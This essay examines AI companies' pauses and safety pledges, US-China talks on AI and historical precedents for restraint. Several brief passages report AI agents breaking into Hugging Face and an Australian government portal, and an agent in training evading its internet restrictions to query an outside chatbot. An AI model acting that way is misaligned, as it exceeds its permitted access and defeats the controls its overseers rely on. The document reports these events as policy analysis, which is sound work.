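OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits when profits large enough to reach it began to look possible. Altman announced in May 2025 that investors would get ordinary shares. He argued that a cap had made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed that spring to lead a $40 billion investment, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with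 about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint its board.

OpenAI's leaders had already described something like Amodei's trap. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it would be hard to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, partly "because the upsides are so tremendous". They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime.

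### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It committed to testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to holding back any model for which it lacked adequate safeguards.

The policy had an early test in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch for almost a week of tests, which found the model less capable than his staff had feared. He called the decision painful. This is a real case of a company putting safety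 before money, though the delay was short.

Three months later Anthropic failed to keep one of the policy's smaller promises. It had said it would define the fourth of its AI safety levels, including the warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete pointed out that the detailed tests were still missing.

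Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when a third version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay on the change, argues that this reasoning is sound, and that this is alarming because the industry's strongest commitment disappeared without anyone having to lie. It also notes that Anthropic had closed a $30 billion investment at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February. The timing proves little, even though it looks bad. Investors paid that price while the old pledge was still in force, so they either didn't think the pledge would cost much or didn't expect Anthropic to keep it.

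The argument that rivals are careless was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, so something else must have changed. It may have been the revenue at stake. Anthropic may also have been disappointed that other companies had written similar policies but no American law had made any of them binding.

Anthropic did lose business over a different principle at about the same time. It refused to let the US defence department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI took the Pentagon's contract. itbb writes in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that Anthropic paid "a real and continuing price" that spring for one of its safety positions, and warns against dismissing the company as a hypocrite. However, turning down a customer is a smaller sacrifice than pausing development while rivals improve.

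### What the companies held back in 2026

The largest acts of restraint so far all date from 2026, after both companies had far more to lose.

| Begun or announced | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release | Until June |
| August | OpenAI paused some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
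| August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in extra safeguards |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October | No new date given at the time |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next large model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic barred new frontier models from research on better ones | 14 days for each model |

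OpenAI's August pause followed a July accident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* also attributes the pause to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, but smaller training runs continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during the security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

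The pause was too short to stop OpenAI from releasing its next product. The company restarted the largest run on 28 August and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

September's restraint probably cost more. On 20 September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI had stopped nearly all work in which its most capable models used tools. It has since said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026), but it gave no figure. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Of everything in the table, this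 decision perhaps has the clearest commercial cost, because OpenAI had a product ready to sell and a month in which to sell it.

The longest wait was for Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account by a software developer, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

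That essay, published on 30 November, also announced the six-week delay, which moves the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, that more than 100 others are following, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time.

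Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. If METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, losing six weeks today means losing roughly as much progress as twelve weeks would have produced at the old pace.

The 14-day rule, which exempts safety work, is a much smaller sacrifice because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken them 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven. The rule therefore has little effect when progress is gradual and delays research more after a large jump, which is when people most need time to study the new model.

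### What a delay costs

Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. According to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the company explained in an earlier draft that new models drive customers' use of Claude and therefore revenue, and that it regards constant, overlapping releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. In that draft it also called safety work "resource-intensive" and its return unclear.

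A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that a company has given anything up for safety. Companies list every risk they can think of so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one. Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, who says Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

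Anthropic's sales are a better guide to how much revenue falling behind costs a company. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by about 140% in the second. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Some people attribute it to the season, and growth rates also tend to fall as a company gets bigger.

The six-week delay would cost Anthropic roughly $14 billion in revenue over a year, a sixth of its October run rate, if it pushed the whole path of revenue back by six weeks. The run rate was rising by about $10 billion a month in October, so it would be about $14 billion lower at any given date than without the delay. The true cost could be much smaller, since Anthropic is still selling and improving its existing models. It could be larger if customers left for a rival and stayed there.

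Safety can also protect revenue. According to the prospectus, a serious accident with any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would also hurt Anthropic, so some of what looks like sacrifice may be ordinary prudence. The day-to-day sacrifice is fairly small. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

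### Why the shares rose

WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay. This added nearly $200 billion to the value of existing shares, about fourteen times the lost revenue roughly estimated above. The rise does not by itself show that investors like restraint, or even that restraint costs nothing.

The rise can't support that conclusion, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. Tech Trenches reported a gain of about 7% in the morning. By 1 p.m. in New York it was 11.4%, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, and it kept growing until the close. A price normally adjusts to an announcement within minutes, so a gain that builds all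 day looks more like steady buying for the index, though some of it may reflect enthusiasm for the essay.

The shares had also been volatile since they were listed on 19 November, so a 16% move was not unusual. They fell 24% from their first close to the $73.85 that Profile reports for 25 November, then rose 24% before the essay appeared.

Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining by "more than a month", so investors knew about most of the delay when they bought the shares. The delay also didn't affect the models then on sale, including Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and two more released on 9 November. Anthropic is holding back general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better, but starting a training run in January instead of November affects sales only later, when the model would have come out.

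Investors may also have noticed that OpenAI called for limits on the same day. If they thought the whole industry was more likely to slow down, they would have worried less about Anthropic losing ground. Isolating the effect of the delay would require an announcement with no index purchase, rival's statement or earlier disclosure, and there hasn't been one so far.

### Offers to slow down together

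Both companies say they would do more if their rivals did the same. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. Buntz (2026) noted in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares.

OpenAI took up the theme in September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described a company looking for somebody else to impose restraint. Altman told staff that month that OpenAI might join rivals in a voluntary slowdown, though agreement could be hard to reach, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Such a shortage makes a pause in training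 somewhat cheaper, as it would for Anthropic.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a more definite proposal in a post called *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, because even a perfectly obedient AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second principle is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

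OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to define the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that predicting each word is as hard for the model as picking one of ten equally likely options. OpenAI regards perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ for models and has promised to publish its own scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

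According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, so perplexity can rank models against each other but does not show how far ahead of a human they are. Tech Trenches criticizes the proposal for including no number, timetable or enforcement body.

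OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This is stronger than anything in the 2018 Charter, but as with the Charter, the company decides when the commitment applies. The post is clearer about why one company won't restrain itself much if others don't. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI as saying that shared standards are needed so that more cautious developers are not put "at a competitive disadvantage".

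### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches asks how anybody outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the run begin in January. Anthropic also decides whether its security has improved enough for the run to start. OpenAI's August slowdown was no easier to follow. According to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, the company would not say when the slowdown began or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

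Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something, because lying about it in a prospectus would be legally risky. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees, so evaluators could check when a training run began. But thezvi writes that neither company is giving the full access it promised, largely because both have trade secrets to protect.

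The 14-day rule is harder to check than a start date because someone would have to know which jobs used the new model and whether each was safety or capabilities work. The two are often hard to tell apart, since better methods for understanding what a model is doing may also help make the next one more capable. Amodei says an evaluator could judge such cases, but he doesn't say in his essay that anyone is doing so.

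### Rules that suit their authors

Critics also suspect the companies of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is meant to control. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a similar charge about the November essay. He says that rules only companies with large legal teams can afford to follow would let the leaders keep others out.

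There is some truth to this. A company that has just raised $81 billion could afford testing, resident evaluators and compulsory waiting periods, but they would be a heavy expense for a newcomer approaching the frontier. The rules Amodei wants would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not those hoping to catch up with Anthropic.

A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress looks more like ordinary lobbying for light regulation than a plan to eliminate competitors. By Tech Trenches' account, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Rules that make it hard to halt a model do little to keep newcomers out. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic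 promised to revise that part. The draft is still embarrassing for a company that publicly asks for strict rules.

Albergotti (2025) replied to Sacks in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, quoted there, agrees that the staff are sincere but thinks this makes matters worse, because a company that worries about safety and builds AI anyway makes it seem acceptable for everyone to build it. The economist Alex Tabarrok's reply, as summarised by UA.News, is that industries usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this argument is happening in public, and much of the public distrusts AI companies.

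It makes more sense to judge a rule by whether it would reduce the danger, and whether a cheaper rule would work as well, than by whether its supporters are sincere. A chemical company may sincerely want a law against dumping waste while knowing that the law will ruin a smaller rival, and the law may still be worth having.

### Handing the lead to the less careful

A delay that only lets a less careful company get ahead could leave everyone worse off. That was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge in February, and it is also the obvious objection to the company's delay in November, since not all of its rivals have slowed down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew the same contrast between OpenAI and Meta in August.

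Amodei answers with a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. His evidence is anecdotal, but there is at least one public example. When Anthropic promised in September to admit resident evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

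Amodei thinks a leading company has more influence on the others, which is supposed to justify moving quite fast to stay near the front. He concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can also set an example, though less powerfully. thezvi argues that if Anthropic can do this from second place, it has less reason to push for first, and that pushing also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence.

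The objection about careless rivals limits how long a company can hold back alone, but a short delay is still possible. The lead in this industry changes every few months, and a company can often recover from a short delay. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the summer and, in thezvi's judgement, clearly had the best model again by late October. A company that is a few months ahead can delay by six weeks and keep its lead, and one that falls behind can catch up later. On Amodei's own account of how close the companies are, a year's delay would be too long for either.

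Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Extending it will be a harder decision than announcing it was if Google or OpenAI has pulled ahead by then.

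## Why have governments not agreed to slow AI development?

The heads of rival AI companies say they would hold back more if their competitors had to as well, and only governments can require that. People have been asking governments to slow AI development since 2023, but neither the United States nor China has agreed.

### The calls

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no government imposed a moratorium. That November, 28 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic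 harm, but promised only to study the risks and work together on them.

In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. An open letter of July 2026 had a milder title, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic had suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for a slowdown in June. It gave few specifics but pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American.

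In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps. Companies would admit independent evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin thinks the industry prefers pacing to a pause because of a "collective fatalism", the belief that if somebody can invent a technology, sooner or later somebody will.

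Amodei gives other reasons in his November essay, where he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He again points to authoritarian states, but he also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. Only the benefits have much to do with economic value, and he writes more about medicine and science than about money.

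### Amodei's five principles

The November essay outlines a possible American law. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe its five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of a powerful model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
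2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test it, and the government can block a model that fails.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with about the same access as employees.
4. A company must wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build a more capable one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until their safety measures have reached a matching standard.

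Amodei compares the waiting period to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's 14-day rule, a 90-day wait delays progress by about 15 days if the new model would make research 20% faster, and by 45 days if the model would double its speed. The wait would slow progress much more in an intelligence explosion. The AI doing the research would always be at least 90 days old, so progress in any 90-day period would depend on models finished before the period began. Improvements could still build on one another, but over months rather than weeks.

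The capability thresholds could cost companies far more than the waiting period because they have no time limit. A company that never met the standard could never move past the threshold. The cost therefore depends on who sets the standard and how strict it is, and the outline of five principles specifies neither.

The proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Some critics want much stricter limits. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that AI safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

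AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, with Republicans following Trump's lead in dismissing calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may pass a bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### The American position

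Two weeks after the companies' leaders called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His reason, quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, was that America leads China "by a lot". He put the lead at a year or a year and a half at least, and said some people thought it was two.

A long lead is a strange reason not to slow down, because if Trump's figure is right, the United States could stop for six months and still be at least six months ahead. InfoCom reports that he has also argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up. If a long lead and a shrinking lead are both reasons to go faster, the argument depends little on the size of the lead.

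He may simply believe that the winner takes everything, which is a belief about first-mover advantage rather than economic growth. In that case, whoever is ahead would want to widen the lead rather than use it to slow down. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him as saying in November that "Whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for all AI.

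On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed it but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its promises.

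Trump has since softened a little. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and called the technology "almost completely good". In Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

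### The Chinese position

China's leaders talk about safety more readily than Trump does, but they haven't offered to slow AI development either. When Xi met Trump on 19 November, he called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. A country could do both while developing AI as fast as possible.

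When a reporter asked in September whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but was willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

China also has large economic plans for AI. Under the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the government wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could probably meet most of these adoption targets with AI that already exists or soon will, so a limit on the most advanced systems would leave much of the plan intact. American firms could also still make much of the money they stand to earn from AI in the next few years under such a limit.

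Even if the United States and China both wanted a limit, they would disagree about its form, because the country in the lead should prefer a pause and the country behind should prefer a cap. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead. If both countries stop for a year, China is still twelve months behind afterward. If they agree to a cap at the present American level, China catches up in a year.

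### The talks

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under the present arrangement in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and to open a channel for contacting each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

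Such a channel could still prevent a war. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government would need a way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. OpenAI's agents have already got into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But the channel would not slow AI development, and in the same article Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

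The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, by the American account, the two leaders also agreed at the Shenzhen summit that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA notes that the agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

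The governments then set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. People close to the Chinese negotiators had described three goals for the November talks to 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster:

- Agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major" one.
- Decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.
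- Bring more countries into the discussion.

Bessent similarly hoped for an exchange of good practice on testing models before release and keeping people in charge. Neither list includes a limit on the speed of AI development. Complete success on 27 November would not have slowed development, though it would have made accidents easier to handle and perhaps made a later agreement easier to write.

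### The chip dispute

The talks coincide with a dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that on 1 December China's commerce ministry called the rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI.

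Amodei's plan needs both chip limits and cooperation, but the limits make cooperation harder. InfoCom reports that he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres. These measures would probably protect American companies' lead, which he wants them to use to proceed carefully. They also give China a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is a way to keep it behind.

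Chip limits could instead help the two countries reach an agreement if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint that it could verify. The American government would have to be willing to bargain over the limits, but Trump told reporters he would be happy to sell China no chips at all.

### How much of the economy depends on AI

Martin cites a projection that AI investment will account for as much as 2.5% of US GDP next year. He concludes that if AI companies held back at a commercial cost, this would probably affect the whole economy.

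AI investment's contribution to growth depends on how fast the investment rises, not on how large it is. If it goes from 2% of GDP to 2.5% in a year, it adds about half a percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2.5%, it adds almost nothing. If it instead falls by half, it subtracts about one and a quarter points from growth, more than half of a normal year's growth in the United States. These figures are upper limits, because GDP counts only what a country produces and many of the chips come from Taiwan. If half the money is spent on imports, the effects are half as large.

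The most quoted figure overstates how much US economic growth depends on AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. That category includes a lot besides AI, and Furman did not subtract imports. He also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more, perhaps enough to make up half the lost growth.

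The stock market depends heavily on AI. In September 2025 Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan calculated that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since the release of ChatGPT. Many Americans save for retirement in funds that track this index, so a fall in AI shares would make them poorer. By a common rule of thumb, households spend about three cents less a year for every dollar of wealth they lose. If slowing AI development cut the value of households' shares by $5 trillion, their spending would fall by about $150 billion a year, or half a per cent of GDP.

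Share prices fell in the week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown, according to Martin. A president who imposed a slowdown would be blamed for the losses immediately, while nobody would see the disaster it prevented.

There are two reasons to doubt that dependence on AI investment is the main obstacle. First, a limit on training more capable models need not stop companies from building data centres, because they don't have enough computing power to serve their current customers. Second, governments were no keener on a pause in March 2023, when the economy depended on AI much less. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $150 billion that year, around a fifth of what they planned for 2026. If anything, governments were less open to restraint then than they are today, since the leaders of the United States and China had not yet promised each other any guardrails.

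### What the public wants

For years, most Americans polled have favoured caution about AI. In 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred speed. The second result is harder to dismiss because Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which was founded to help the United States stay ahead of China.

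People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up. They might answer differently if the question mentioned China or the value of their pensions.

Voters acted on their views in the November midterm elections. Stanton reports that they sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI", and WGCU reports that voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. But much of the anger about data centres concerns noise and pollution, which governments could address by moving the data centres elsewhere. Trump told communities to make the companies pay them and not to shut the data centres off. He also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad.

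So far public opinion has changed what politicians say more than what they do. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027. But most people who tell pollsters they want a slowdown probably vote mainly on other issues.

### Telling the obstacles apart

AI's economic value is one possible reason governments haven't agreed to slow its development. Other possible reasons are military rivalry, distrust, the difficulty of verifying an agreement, lobbying and disbelief in the danger. These usually occur together, but each would leave different evidence if it were the main obstacle.

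| Obstacle | What we would expect to see if it were the main one | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Economic gains | Governments refuse even a limit that binds every rival and that they can check | Neither government has publicly proposed such a limit to the other |
| Military rivalry | Governments accept limits on commercial AI but exempt their armed forces | The one limit they reportedly agreed on is military |
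| Distrust | Each side offers to slow down if the other does, and neither believes the other | Each accuses the other of bad faith, but neither has made the offer |
| Lack of verification | Negotiators settle the terms, then fail to agree on inspections | They are still defining a "major" risk |
| Lobbying | Governments change their position when companies change theirs | Company leaders asked for a slower pace, and Trump refused |
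| Disbelief in the risk | Leaders become more willing to accept limits after accidents | Trump went from "no brakes" to "joint guardrails" in two months |

Governments haven't yet proposed anything to verify, so the difficulty of verification can't be what is stopping them now, though it may well be the hardest problem in the end.

The military agreement is weaker evidence against military rivalry than it looks. An army gives up little by promising to keep a person involved in major operations, nobody can check whether it keeps the promise, and the promise puts no limit on how capable the AI may be. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December that the United States was not trying to strangle China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. A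 government that insists on staying ahead militarily will find it hard to accept equal limits on a technology it expects to decide wars.

Lobbying is difficult to judge from public statements. Company leaders may ask for a slowdown in an essay while their lobbyists ask for something weaker, and chip makers and investors have their own interests. On chip exports, for instance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, both favoured selling to China. Still, the September calls for a slowdown came from the heads of the companies it would restrain, and they did not persuade the president. This suggests that lobbying is not the main obstacle.

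Trump's change of tone between September and November fits the view that leaders resist restraint because they don't believe in the danger. By November, computer outages in the United States had grown bad enough for him to replace the White House's cyber director, while AI was no less valuable and China no less of a rival. But his party had also just lost the midterms, and he was coming home from a friendly summit and wanted something to announce. Another explanation, from Chan, is that confidence in America's lead gives Trump more freedom to talk. The reason for the change will be clearer if the guardrails ever include something that costs money.

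Disbelief and economic motives are also hard to separate, because people tend to doubt a danger when believing in it would cost them money. A president whose economic record depends on AI has a motive to believe the optimists. One could tell the two apart by looking at countries with little AI industry to lose. If their governments took the danger much more seriously than the US government does on the same evidence, economic motives would explain part of the American doubt.

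The United States and China would probably struggle to agree on slowing AI even if no money were at stake. Their militaries have been working on a memorandum to prevent accidents between their forces, which would not reduce anyone's growth or share prices. The Korea Times reports that progress has still been slow, partly because officials within the American government disagree about it.

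## What has made countries give up a profitable technology, and could it work for AI?

Countries and scientists have held back valuable technologies before, sometimes for decades. In 1974 and 1975 biologists limited their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries have promised never to build nuclear weapons. Since the late 1990s farmers in the European Union have grown very few genetically modified (GM) crops.

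| | Recombinant DNA | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nuclear weapons | GM crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | Discoveries, and perhaps new drugs years later | Cheap refrigerants, sprays and foams | Security and status, but little money | Somewhat higher yields or lower costs |
| Who would have received it | Researchers, then drug companies and patients | A few chemical companies and their customers | Governments and armed forces | Seed companies and farmers |
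| Substitute | Other experiments, or the same ones later in safer laboratories | New chemicals at modest cost | The protection of a nuclear ally | Ordinary crops, and imported GM feed |
| How others could detect cheating | Colleagues and published papers | Trade records and air samples | Inspections and spying | Tests on seeds and food |
| How long restraint has lasted | Seven months for the moratorium, a few years for the strictest rules | Since 1987 | Since 1970, with exceptions | Since about 1998 |

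The biologists gave up the least. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. The following February a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty that cites Asilomar as a precedent, notes that the rules still forbade some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from organisms that cause serious disease.

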